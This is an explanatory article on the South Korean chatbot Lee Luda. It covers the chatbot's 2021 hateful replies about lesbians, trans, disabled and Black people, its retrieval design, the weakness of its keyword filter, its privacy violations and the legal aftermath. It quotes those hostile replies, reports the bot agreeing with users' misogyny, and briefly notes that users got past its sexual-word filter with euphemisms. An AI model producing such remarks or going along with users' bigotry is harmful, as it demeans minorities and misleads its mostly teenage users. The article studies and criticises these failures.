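# Lee Luda's discriminatory remarks and the suspension of the chatbot in January 2021

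## What was Lee Luda, and what did it say?

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 12 January 2021, after users shared screenshots of hostile replies about lesbians, disabled people, Black people and several other groups. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* treats the affair as the start of a nationwide discussion of AI ethics in South Korea. English-language articles also spell the name Iruda or Lee Lu-da.

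Scatter Lab gave Luda's persona, the fictional character whose voice the chatbot imitated, details such as a taste for fried chicken, according to Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, an article from the Korea JoongAng Daily. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said the character was a young woman because the company was considering both male and female chatbots and the female version came out first. Some critics saw Luda as the kind of obedient, cute young woman that misogynist male developers would invent. Kim rejected this in an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, saying that the developers were women in their twenties and thirties, including the product manager, Choi Ye-ji.

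Lee Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Lee, in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, added that over 80 percent of them were teenagers. The Korea Times (2023) later gave a round figure of 800,000, and Kim said 820,000 in the August 2021 interview. While the service was still running, Daum News had reported only 320,000 users and 70 million chats, but that count was probably some days old when it appeared. Some users became attached to the character. Kim spoke of letters that arrived after the suspension, including one from a person whom the chatbot had wished a happy birthday when their own parents had not.

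A chatbot like Lee Luda learns how conversations usually go from text called training data. If people in that text tend to answer a certain kind of message in a certain way, the model does the same, even when the reply is unpleasant. Lee Luda's training data came from messages between real couples on KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, and users admired the resulting chatbot for its natural tone and command of internet slang.

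### The recorded remarks

The fullest exchange on record comes from a screenshot posted on 9 January 2021 by Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the web portal Daum. In it, a user asked the chatbot why it was "sensitive about lesbians" and why it disliked them. According to Choi, in *Looks Like Lesbian Genitalia"… 'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, the chatbot answered that it really hated homosexuality, adding, "I dislike it because it seems low-class, it gives me goosebumps". The user already assumed that the chatbot disliked lesbians, so the screenshot probably shows a follow-up to something earlier in the conversation. The phrase about genitalia in the article's English headline matches nothing in the article's own translation of the reply. The most likely cause is the Korean noun *jil*, which can mean either "quality" or "vagina"; a remark about low quality seems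 to have been mistranslated as one about anatomy.

Other outlets carried shorter versions. The Korea Herald reported that the chatbot responded to the word "lesbian" with "I really hate them, they look disgusting", while Daum News reported that a user asked about its attitude to lesbianism and it replied "I really hate it" and "It's disgusting." The Guardian and Lee, writing in the Korea Times, both quote "creepy". The quotes overlap in wording and may come from several conversations or from different translations of one screenshot. *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*, an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, describes a broader reply in which the chatbot said it "despised" gays and lesbians.

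Two outlets report different replies about trans people. TNW's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’ and using racist* (2021) quotes "Yuck, I really hate them" as the answer to a question about trans people. In the South China Morning Post's example, the chatbot told the user "Don't repeat the same question" and then wrote "I said I don't like them." Neither outlet gives the user's question. The second reply reads as if the user had asked several times, but a chatbot's complaint about repetition is weak evidence of that.

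English translations of Lee Luda's remark about disability differ on who would die. Daum News gives the question as "What would you do if you were disabled?" and the answer as "I'd rather die." The South China Morning Post and The Korea Times also report that the chatbot would "rather die" than live as a disabled person. But Buaeri's *Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* gives the question as "What if someone is disabled?" and the answer as "They have no choice but to die". Buaeri's later article, *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended... Apology for Hate Speech and Personal Information*, gives the answer as "They inevitably have to die". The first-person answer treats a disabled life as not worth having, but the third-person answer is a good deal worse because it condemns other people to death.

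All of these could be translations of the same Korean sentence. Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear, so a translator into English has to add an "I" or a "they". The English reports do not print the Korean, so the original meaning is uncertain, but the first-person reading has better support. It appears in three outlets, although the Korea Times's 2023 wording is close enough to the Agence France-Presse report that it may not be independent. The third-person reading appears only in the English edition of Asia Economy, which also ran the garbled headline about lesbians. Lee adds, without giving the question or context, that the chatbot described disabled people as "wrong".

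Buaeri reports that Lee Luda said "they look creepy" in a reply about Black people, and the South China Morning Post cites a screenshot in which the chatbot said it "hated" them. According to TNW, it also referred to Black people by a Korean racial slur. None of these accounts includes what the user had written, so it is unclear whether the user used the slur first.

Buaeri and Lee both reported that the chatbot called the subway seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting". No quoted reply insults pregnant women directly, so accounts that list them among the chatbot's targets need a small correction. The remark seems aimed at the women the seats are for, but one word about seating is weaker evidence of hostility than the long reply about lesbians.

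The chatbot also called the people behind #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment and assault, "just ignorant", and added "I absolutely scorn it", according to the South China Morning Post. In an exchange reported by Daum News, a user asked "Do you mean women's rights are not important?" and the chatbot answered "I personally think so." The user supplied the opinion and the chatbot agreed. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a longer conversation of this kind. A user told the chatbot to stop being a feminist, and it replied that it was just about to. When told that feminism sucks, it agreed. When the user called feminists pigs, it wrote "Got it lol" and remarked that the user's words were somewhat scary. Such replies are evidence that the chatbot went along with whatever users said. The reply about lesbians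 is different because the chatbot itself brought up low class and goosebumps.

### How far the screenshots can be trusted

All of these quotations come from screenshots that users took and posted. Scatter Lab has not published a log of the conversations, and there is no public count of such replies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 106*, the case's entry in a public register of AI harms, relies on the same screenshots. Its summary describes a chatbot "shown in screenshots" to have used bigoted language about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Another listing, the AI Incident Database's *Luda*, says "allegedly shown in screenshots". *Incident 106* collects 13 press reports, but these don't indicate how many hostile replies there were, since two come from the Yonhap news agency and others, including TNW's and the Guardian's, draw on Yonhap. The entry gives the incident date as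 23 December 2020, which is the day of the launch, but none of the quoted remarks is dated that early.

Cho and colleagues assembled the closest thing to a systematic sample of the chatbot's conversations. They collected posts from 1 to 8 January 2021 on its fan board at DC Inside, a Korean forum similar to Reddit, choosing that period because it came before an influx of trolls. After removing duplicates, unreadable images and screenshots they suspected were fake, they had 639 conversations, which they sorted by topic and by the user's apparent aim. About 42 percent were friendly or romantic chat. Hate speech or contentious social issues were the main topic of 61, or 9.55 percent.

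The researchers coded mainly what the user had written, so that last figure is not the share of conversations in which the chatbot was hateful. A conversation in which the user ranted and the chatbot changed the subject would still count. The researchers' agreement with one another on this category was also only moderate. And people post screenshots because something in them is striking or funny, so any collection of posts is a poor guide to ordinary use.

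The sample is more helpful on whether users provoked the replies. Provocation was common. In 72 of the 639 posts the user was trying to draw out the chatbot's views on social issues, and in another 54 the user was testing its reaction to hate speech or sexual harassment. But Cho and colleagues also found conversations in which the chatbot raised controversial content first, with users who had no intention of testing it and who told the forum how astonished they were. Provocation therefore does not explain all of the controversial content, although the paper does not say how many such conversations there were or how many of them involved remarks about minorities.

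The screenshots cannot show how often the chatbot produced hostile replies. If the 70 million chats in the Daum News report were single messages, a rate of one hostile reply per million would have produced 70, more than enough to supply every quotation in the press. A rate of one per thousand would have produced 70,000, and the newspapers might still have printed the same dozen quotations.

Screenshots can be forged, but Kim did not call any of Luda's offensive comments fake when they came up in the August 2021 interview. Kim answered that AI cannot yet judge its own biases, and soon added that there are "so many ways to tempt AI to say discriminative remarks." Two questions earlier, Kim had said that 19 of about 20 controversial screen captures "were either manipulated or mosaics", the second word apparently meaning images with parts blurred out. That answer was about personal data. The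 interviewer had asked whether the old chatbot repeated sentences verbatim from its database, and Kim was explaining that the company had removed details such as account numbers and addresses.

Scatter Lab did not deny the remarks at the time either, though it was best placed to expose a forgery and had an obvious interest in doing so. In a statement on 11 January 2021, as Buaeri reported it, the company apologised for "instances where Iruda made discriminatory remarks against certain minority groups" and said that it had already dealt with the previously known cases. This is the best evidence that the chatbot did produce replies of this kind, but it does not authenticate any one screenshot. A remark that only one outlet reports, such as the description of disabled people as "wrong", is no more certain than that report.

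## Where did the discriminatory replies come from?

Lee Luda answered its users with sentences that other people had typed in private KakaoTalk chats. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection regulator, established this in an investigation that ended on 28 April 2021. The chatbot could therefore give a hostile reply either by repeating a hostile sentence or by sending a harmless sentence in answer to a question about a minority.

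### The chats and what Scatter Lab did with them

The chats came from two of the company's earlier apps, Science of Love and Textat. Science of Love gave dating advice. According to Oh, a user downloaded a KakaoTalk chat log, submitted it and paid about $4.50, and the app reported whether the other person seemed to have romantic feelings. It based this on factors such as average response time, who tended to text first, and the phrases and emoticons in the messages. This gave Scatter Lab a large stock of casual, intimate Korean that was well suited to a chatbot meant to sound like a friend, but people also say things to a partner that they would not say in public.

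Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the regulator found Scatter Lab had used this material in two ways. The company trained its model on about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users. It also used about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties to build a response database, the store of ready-made sentences from which Lee Luda picked its replies. Park's *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021) and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* give the same figures, though both rely on the regulator's findings. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that a Seoul court repeated the training data figures in a June 2025 ruling, and lists the case as under appeal.

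The chatbot could only reply with sentences from its response database, and the training data affected which one it chose. If a man had written something hateful to his girlfriend, his message might have influenced that choice, but the chatbot could not have repeated it unless the company had put it in the database by mistake.

Most press reports round 9.4 billion up to 10 billion. Lee gives 100 billion, probably because of a translation error. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so 10 billion is "100 *eok*", and a translator can easily keep the 100 but write "billion" for *eok*. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* explains how the two correct figures are related: Scatter Lab collected about 10 billion items and selected 100 million of them, roughly one in a hundred, for the database.

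Reports also differ on whether these items were conversations, messages or sentences. The regulator counted sentences, which is consistent with the totals. Dividing 9.4 billion by 600,000 gives about 15,700 per user, a plausible number of sentences for a couple's chat history but far too many for separate conversations.

Scatter Lab cleaned the response database. According to Oh's account of the company's ethics guideline, it removed sentences that did not suit a female student, such as talk of compulsory military service or a professional job. *이루다 Overview*, a survey of the chatbot's technology by Yoon, a researcher at Hanyang University, adds that the company removed duplicates and low-quality replies. Kim told 채 that the company also deleted all "letters and numbers", presumably meaning Latin letters, to remove personal details. None of these steps would have removed an insult in plain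 Korean. A sentence expressing disgust at lesbians could easily have come from a female student, so a check for consistency with the persona would have let it through.

### How the chatbot picked a sentence

Lee Luda was a retrieval-based chatbot: it selected an existing sentence as its reply instead of composing a new one. Scatter Lab's chatbot engine, Pingpong, already used this method in 2019, according to slides from a company seminar (백, 2019, *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network*), which describe retrieval as choosing the best of a set of prepared answers. *DBERT* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2022) gives Luda as an example of retrieval and notes that it took account of earlier messages as well as the latest one.

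The details of the model are less certain. The Korea Herald wrote that Luda was "believed to use" a Google technique called "mesh autoencoders", but did not say who believed it. The term is normally used in 3D graphics. The newspaper may have garbled a description of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to guess masked words in a text. Luda more likely used Dialogue-BERT, which Yoon describes as a model that Scatter Lab trained on chats.

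According to Yoon, an early version of Luda first searched the response database for promising sentences and then ranked them with an improved form of a method called a poly-encoder. Scatter Lab's *Poly-encoders* (2020), a set of slides from ten months before the launch, explains this family of methods. The slides show what the company was studying and don't prove what it eventually ran, but most systems of this kind use the same basic procedure.

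In the simplest version, the model turns the recent conversation, c, and each stored sentence, r, into lists of numbers called vectors. The company can compute the sentence vectors in advance to save time. The model multiplies each sentence's vector by the conversation's vector, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score, s(c, r). The chatbot sends the sentence with the highest score. A poly-encoder uses several vectors for the conversation, because a single one loses too much information when the conversation is long.

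The model learns to produce useful scores from real chats. For each conversation, the training procedure raises the score of the message that actually came next and lowers the scores of messages from other conversations. The slides turn the scores into probabilities as follows:

P(r | c) ≈ exp s(c, r) / Σₖ exp s(c, rₖ)

P(r | c) is the probability that sentence r follows conversation c, and the sum runs over all candidate sentences rₖ. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is kind, true or acceptable, so a disgusted reply can get a high score.

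Yoon also mentions further training on examples labeled for sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), Google's measure of whether a reply makes sense and is specific to the conversation. This training would have helped against vague or confused replies, but not necessarily against hostile ones, which can be both sensible and specific.

This example and its scores are invented. A user asks, "What do you think of gay people?", and the database contains only three sentences.

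| Stored sentence | Score s(c, r) | Probability of coming next |
|---|---|---|
| "Ugh, I can't stand them, they give me the creeps" | 3.4 | 78% |
| "I've never really thought about it" | 2.1 | 21% |
| "Let's get chicken tonight" | −1.0 | 1% |

The chatbot sends the first sentence, which fits the question well because it gives an opinion about some group of people or things. The sentence contains no swearword or slur, and the woman who originally typed it may have been talking about something unrelated to the question, such as spiders.

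Several of Lee Luda's reported replies could have arisen like this. "I really hate them" and "they look creepy" do not name any group. "I'd rather die" is a common exaggeration, and somebody could have typed it about a blind date years before a user asked the chatbot about being disabled. Kim gave a similar example in the August 2021 interview with 채, saying that "I don't like that person" is not discriminatory in itself but can become so in context. The long reply about homosexuality is harder to explain this way, because a sentence calling something low-class and saying that it causes goosebumps would fit fewer innocent subjects.

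The model could also misjudge how well a reply fits. 황, 이 and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* that response selection models tend to score some unsuitable sentences above the right answer because they rely on similarity of meaning. A sentence on the same topic as the question can be chosen even if it is a poor reply. The study did not test Lee Luda, but the weakness would matter for any chatbot with 100 million sentences to choose from.

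### Why the keyword filter did not stop them

Scatter Lab's main defence was a keyword filter, a rule that blocks messages containing listed words. Kim told 채 that the company had piloted the chatbot with some 2,000 people for about six months before the launch, picked out biased and violent keywords from the conversations, and banned the chatbot from using them. Kim admitted this was "insufficient". About 400 times as many people talked to Luda after the launch, and they inevitably brought up subjects and words that the pilot users had not.

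A longer keyword list would have helped with some replies. A filter can catch a word like the Korean racial slur that TNW reported, so if the report is right, either the slur wasn't on the list or the filter failed to recognise it. But most of the quoted replies consist of ordinary words. A filter that blocked "hate" would also block "I hate Mondays". Blocking "lesbian" would prevent the hostile exchange in Lee Jae-woong's screenshot, but it would also stop a lesbian user from telling the chatbot about her girlfriend. While the service was still running, The Korea Herald reported Kim's view that filtering keywords could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

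In *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, Go, Nam and Song (2022) provide the best evidence on how common this problem is in Korean chats. They used about 1.4 million words of messenger conversations compiled by the National Institute of Korean Language in 2019. They picked out every expression they considered unethical, sorted these into four types, and counted both the expressions and the words in them.

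| Type | Expressions | Words | Average words per expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 2,769 | 2,842 | 1.0 |
| Hateful or discriminatory | 172 | 1,347 | 7.8 |
| Aggressive | 74 | 136 | 1.8 |
| Sexual | 29 | 146 | 5.0 |

Swearing is nearly always a single word, so a list of words can in principle deal with it. Hateful and discriminatory expressions are much longer on average, and many extend over several messages. In one of the paper's examples, which contains no slurs, a person tells a friend never to go to China, the friend asks why, and the person answers that it is really dirty and the water is hard to drink.

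Insults about gender, however, were very often single words, and the most frequent was *hannam*, a derogatory term for Korean men, which appeared 19 times. Slurs for Japanese and Chinese people also stood out. A filter with a good enough word list would catch these. But Go and colleagues found that rude words are often harmless. The Korean word for "crazy" appeared 678 times, and in 426 of these it only added emphasis, so a filter that blocked the word would have been wrong 63 percent of the time. Such mistakes would harm a chatbot whose main attraction was its natural slang.

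Scatter Lab stored individual sentences, which probably made the problem worse, because an exchange like the one about China would have been split up. Even a careful human reader would have no reason to delete "It's really dirty" by itself, since the remark is prejudiced only when the chatbot sends it in answer to a question about China.

A filter that looks at the whole exchange is more likely to work. Go and colleagues note that Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, had little success with a word list in the first version of its comment filter and later released a version that considers context. In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues studied more than six million pairs of messages from the chatbot Simsimi and observed that even rude words can get past many of the filters companies use when people deliberately misspell them.

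Lee Luda should have been easier to control in one respect than a generative model, which composes a new sentence word by word, because every sentence it sent was already in its response database. Yoon points out that a company can remove bad replies from such a database, although the checking is expensive. A person who checked one sentence per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 14 years to check 100 million sentences, and would still miss those that were offensive only as answers to particular questions.

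### Whether the prejudice came from the chats

The regulator established how the chatbot was designed and how much data it used, but not whether the stored sentences were themselves prejudiced. Scatter Lab suggested they were. According to Daum News, the company's position was that when a user raised a subject related to prejudice, Luda "only passes on what she's heard". The company's account deserves some weight because it had access to the data, but that account also shifted the blame onto the people who wrote the messages.

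Oh is more cautious, because Scatter Lab has not disclosed whether the Science of Love chats contained discriminatory talk. Oh thinks a biased collection of text is a more likely cause than users' influence after the launch, but doubts that conversations between heterosexual couples would be full of hatred of homosexuality.

The private chats would not have to be full of prejudice to contain many discriminatory sentences. Go and colleagues found 172 hateful or discriminatory expressions in their corpus, about one in every 8,000 words. If the 100 million sentences in the response database averaged three words each, which is only a guess, the same rate would give about 37,000 such expressions. The real number could be quite different, because the people in the corpus were not all couples and many of the expressions would be lost when the chats were cut into single sentences. The targets in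 the corpus also differ from those in Luda's replies. Nationality, race, gender, age and region accounted for 92 percent of the words in this category, while disability was a minor topic and sexual orientation was not a separate one. Still, it would be surprising if 100 million sentences from private chats contained no prejudice.

The corpus also suggests why couples might express it. Go and colleagues did not find a single case in which someone aimed a discriminatory expression at the other person in the chat. The targets were people outside the conversation, and the researchers think that friends of similar age and background feel little need to be careful about them. The chatbot's users often asked about such groups. (The paper's introduction blames Luda's behaviour on what users typed to it, which conflicts with Oh's account, but the counts do not depend on this.)

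No published source traces any of Lee Luda's remarks to a specific stored sentence. The closest evidence concerns private data. Asia Economy's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* mentions reports that details such as bank account numbers had appeared unaltered, which would mean the chatbot sometimes repeated stored text word for word. Kim disputed most of the screenshots on this point, and in any case they do not show where the hostile remarks came from.

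Outside researchers could not have traced the replies to their original chats. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022), for instance, was again based only on users' screenshots. Scatter Lab could have searched its database for each quoted reply and looked up the original chat, but it has not published any such search. It told 채 that by August 2021 it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected to develop the chatbot.

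## How did Scatter Lab respond, and why did it suspend the service?

Scatter Lab at first defended Lee Luda, then apologised and took the chatbot offline. On 15 January 2021, it promised to destroy the database and model behind the chatbot. By then, the company faced complaints about its use of private chats as well as the chatbot's remarks.

### From the first forum posts to the shutdown

The earliest controversy was about how users treated the chatbot. According to Oh, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men, on 30 December 2020, a week after the launch. Other users wrote guides to making the chatbot a "sex slave". The service blocked a list of sexual words, but Choi reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy Following Sexual Harassment Allegations* that some users got round it with euphemisms.

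Kim replied on the development team's blog on Friday 8 January. The Korea Herald reported that he had expected the controversy, because the company knew from its earlier services that people would say socially unacceptable things to an AI. He thought it made little difference whether the user or the AI was male or female. The company would use the hostile messages to train the chatbot, with the first results due by the end of March, and would keep the service running in the meantime. This defence was awkward because, if the company had foreseen the abuse, it had less excuse for launching with a keyword filter that Kim himself considered inadequate.

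Over the weekend the criticism shifted to the chatbot's own remarks. On 9 January Lee Jae-woong, the founder of Daum, posted the screenshot about lesbians and urged the company to suspend the service until it had undergone a "social audit" on discrimination and hatred. The next day he made the condition more specific, saying the chatbot should return only after passing minimum tests for discrimination and hate, as Bu Aeri reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*.

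Asia Economy reported on 10 January that users of Science of Love were also protesting because they believed their KakaoTalk chats had leaked, and that people were demanding an end to the Lee Luda service under the hashtag #Stop_Iruda_Operation. Scatter Lab answered that it had anonymised the data. It apologised for not telling users specifically about the new use and offered to delete the data of anyone who objected.

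On Monday 11 January the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association called for the service to be suspended. According to Lim's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*, the association said that Scatter Lab had not cleaned and selected its data properly and should relaunch the chatbot only after applying AI ethics guidelines. It also criticised users, saying that sexual harassment of a chatbot might not be a legal problem but was certainly an ethical one. That afternoon Scatter Lab apologised and announced a temporary suspension.

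Sources differ on whether the service closed on Monday 11 January or Tuesday 12 January. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) and The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) give Monday. Lee's *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* (2021) and the August 2021 interview with Kim give Tuesday. The company probably announced the suspension on Monday, and some users could still chat until Tuesday. Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) quotes Monday's statement but describes the suspension as yet to happen. The often repeated figure of 20 days fits either date, because 11 January was the twentieth day of the service and 12 January was 20 days after the launch.

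On Friday 15 January the company announced that it would destroy Luda's database and conversation model once the official investigations were over. It continued to deny that either could leak personal information. According to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021), the company said it was discarding them because users were anxious, and it had not yet decided whether to keep the Luda character. The company did not promise to delete all of the original chats, but Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reported that it would delete Science of Love and Textat data when users asked.

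### What the company apologised for

In its statement of 11 January, Scatter Lab admitted that the chatbot had made discriminatory remarks. According to Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company said it had filtered discriminatory expressions whenever it found them during beta testing and was now adding newly discovered words to the filter. The immediate remedy was therefore a longer keyword list, although Kim had explained three days earlier that keywords could not stop every inappropriate conversation.

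The company also said that the remarks did "not reflect the thoughts of our company", as translated in PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started 'really hating' lesbians* (2021). This was probably true, but it did not answer the main criticism. Lee Jae-woong's complaint was that the company had released a chatbot that told users it hated lesbians. The company was responsible for releasing it, whatever its own views were.

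The statement also described Luda as "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people" and said it still had a lot to learn. Oh criticises the comparison to a child because it presents a failure as an early mistake and spreads the responsibility among everyone who talks to the system. Oh adds that, in another interview, Kim described Luda's behaviour with a Korean word for "disrespectful" that older people use almost exclusively about the young.

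Oh's criticism is convincing, especially because Lee Luda could only send sentences from a response database that Scatter Lab had built, whereas a child may repeat a stranger's insult that the parents could not have kept the child from hearing. The comparison to a child also fits poorly with a persona who was supposed to be a university student.

The company conceded less about its use of data. It said it had used the Science of Love messages within the terms of its privacy policy, and regretted only that it had not explained this clearly enough. It also said it had removed names, email addresses, numbers and English text, and that no personally identifiable information had leaked. But Yonhap reported that the company admitted its filter had missed some real names, depending on the context.

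Scatter Lab had told users that all the training data was de-identified. But according to Jo, the regulator found in April that the company had trained the model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the chats. Kim's later description of removing letters and numbers may have been accurate for the response database, but the company's assurance to users had also covered the training data.

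### The remarks or the privacy allegations?

Oh attributes the suspension mainly to privacy. In Oh's account, the company changed the conversation algorithm after users pointed out the hate speech, but stopped the service only after the privacy allegations. Oh writes that the Personal Information Protection Commission's intervention led directly to the shutdown.

The dates partly support this. Kim had intended to improve the chatbot while it was running, but the company abandoned that plan a day after the data complaints were reported. Lim wrote that the regulator and the Korea Internet & Security Agency began looking into the allegations on the day of the suspension. The company also faced a legal risk over the data that it apparently did not face over the remarks. Chae (2021), in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, found no reported investigation of the remarks on 14 January.

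But the remarks had become a major controversy only that same weekend, so the timing does not show whether the remarks, the data issue or both led to the suspension. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator opened its official investigation on 12 January, after the company had announced the suspension, and none of the reports mentions an order to stop the service. Scatter Lab apologised for the remarks before addressing the data issue, and Pulse gave both as reasons for the suspension.

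The complaints about hateful replies and privacy probably both contributed to the suspension, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. The privacy allegations explain much better why Scatter Lab decided to destroy the database and model. If hateful replies had been the only problem, the company could have kept adding keywords to its filter and training the chatbot to reply better, as it had planned. Neither step would have satisfied people who objected to the use of their private chats.

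### Was the company or society to blame?

Lee Jae-woong argued that the company was responsible, even if some users had deliberately provoked the chatbot. He reasoned that people design an AI system, select its data and train it, so they should check whether the results are discriminatory. In his view, the company should correct the training data if it is biased. He considered it unacceptable to blame the software or the data.

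Jeon Chang-bae, the chairman of the ethics association, similarly told Lee of the Korea Times that deep learning can produce unpredictable results, so Scatter Lab should have run enough simulations and beta tests before the launch. The company had run a pilot, but with far too few people.

Namgung Hoon, chief executive of Kakao Games, an affiliate of the company behind KakaoTalk, defended Scatter Lab. According to Bu's *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*, he argued that Luda had learned from young people's conversations and had only exposed hatred and discrimination that already existed among them, so society should reflect on itself. He said Luda's answers would be unacceptable from an AI teacher or counsellor, but Luda was just one of many characters to come. He feared that inappropriate regulation would stifle a young industry, and applauded Scatter Lab for launching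 the service.

Namgung was right that Scatter Lab did not invent the prejudice. But even if every hostile reply came from a real prejudiced message, its writer had sent it to one partner or friend, while Scatter Lab put such sentences into a product that more than 750,000 people used. Some of the replies may also have been harmless in their original chats and so not have reflected anyone's prejudice.

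The comparison with teachers and counsellors is partly reasonable, since people expect different things from different characters. But Scatter Lab presented Luda as a friend, and most of its users were teenagers. A friend's disgust might well hurt a gay teenager more than a teacher's would.

People who blame society for Luda's remarks can still support regulation. According to PinkNews, Jang Hye-young, a Justice Party lawmaker, agreed that Luda had reproduced society's prejudices but concluded that the National Assembly should prohibit discrimination. Jang had proposed an anti-discrimination bill, and Lee Jae-woong wanted such a law to cover chatbots, AI job interviews and news services. Namgung's concern about innovation was a separate argument, and its weight depends on what a law would require. Testing for hostile replies before launch would cost a company far less than a ban on open-ended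 chatbots.

### Investigations, lawsuits and the law

The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on 28 April 2021, made up of a penalty of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. (Oh's paper gives the total as 133 million, which is probably a mistake.) It was the first time the regulator had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

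All eight violations concerned the company's handling of data, not the chatbot's remarks. The privacy policies of Science of Love and Textat mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their chats would be used for Luda. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. It had also posted 1,431 chat sentences, containing 22 first names and 34 locations, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

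The fine was small, at about 170 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 people whose chats the company had used, or about 1.6 percent of the 6.4 billion won that Oh says the company had raised from investors.

On 3 February 2021, civic groups including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy petitioned the National Human Rights Commission of Korea to address the chatbot's remarks. Daum News' *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda* reported that they asked it to investigate human rights violations and recommend compensation for people whose data the company had used. According to Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they also wanted impact assessments, audits and an equality act as a basis for regulating discrimination by AI.

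The commission dismissed the petition on 30 July. According to Lee's *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech"*, it said it could not investigate Luda's hate speech because Luda "is not a person". The groups called this a fundamental misunderstanding of AI and responsibility. They had a point, because the people who built and released a chatbot can answer for its words even though the chatbot cannot. But the commission may have had no power to investigate a company for such remarks.

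The commission said at the time that it might take up the issue as a matter of policy. In May 2022 it issued AI guidelines that included a ban on discrimination (Cho, *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*). These were recommendations to the government, and companies did not have to follow them.

Science of Love users had more success suing for damages over the use of their data. When they began the suit in January 2021, about 300 people were expected to take part. On 12 June 2025, about four years after the regulator's decision, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay up to 400,000 won per person. According to Hogan Lovells, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have exempted it from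 needing consent. Scatter Lab has appealed.

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. In *AI Governance and Information Rights*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation interview, the campaign group AI Civil Action says that the act provides for assessments of AI's impact on human rights, but complains that it is mainly designed to support the industry and that the government did not consult the Human Rights Commission.

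A requirement to assess a chatbot's impact is much weaker than a ban on discriminatory replies, because a company could find a risk of hostile remarks and release the chatbot anyway. South Korea also had no comprehensive anti-discrimination law in 2021, after 14 years of debate, and Oh noted in 2025 that it still had none. A company would therefore probably still break no general rule in Korean law if its chatbot said what Lee Luda said about lesbians or disabled people.

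### What changed in Luda 2.0

Scatter Lab launched a second version, Luda 2.0, on its own platform on 27 October 2022. By then it had changed how it checked its data, how the chatbot produced replies, and how it treated abusive users.

In the August 2021 interview with 채, Kim said that for its new data checks the company wrote a guideline based on government guidance, research on AI ethics and social norms, and three people then judged whether each piece of data was discriminatory. With three reviewers, one person's blind spot is less likely to decide the result. But if they see each sentence by itself, they will still miss sentences that are hateful only in context.

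The new chatbot ran on Luda Gen1, a generative model that took context into account. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the company no longer let it send sentences written by people. Kim had given an example of this idea in 2021, in which the chatbot learns from "I'm still doing this" and might then say "I'm working hard". The change was a direct response to the privacy complaints. Its effect on discriminatory replies was less certain, because using context may help the model avoid accidental insults, but a generative model can also produce insults that no reviewer has seen.

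Scatter Lab also introduced a model to detect abuse and penalties for users. These measures could discourage people from sexualising or provoking the chatbot, but they would not help a user who asked an innocent question and received a hostile answer, as some had in January 2021.

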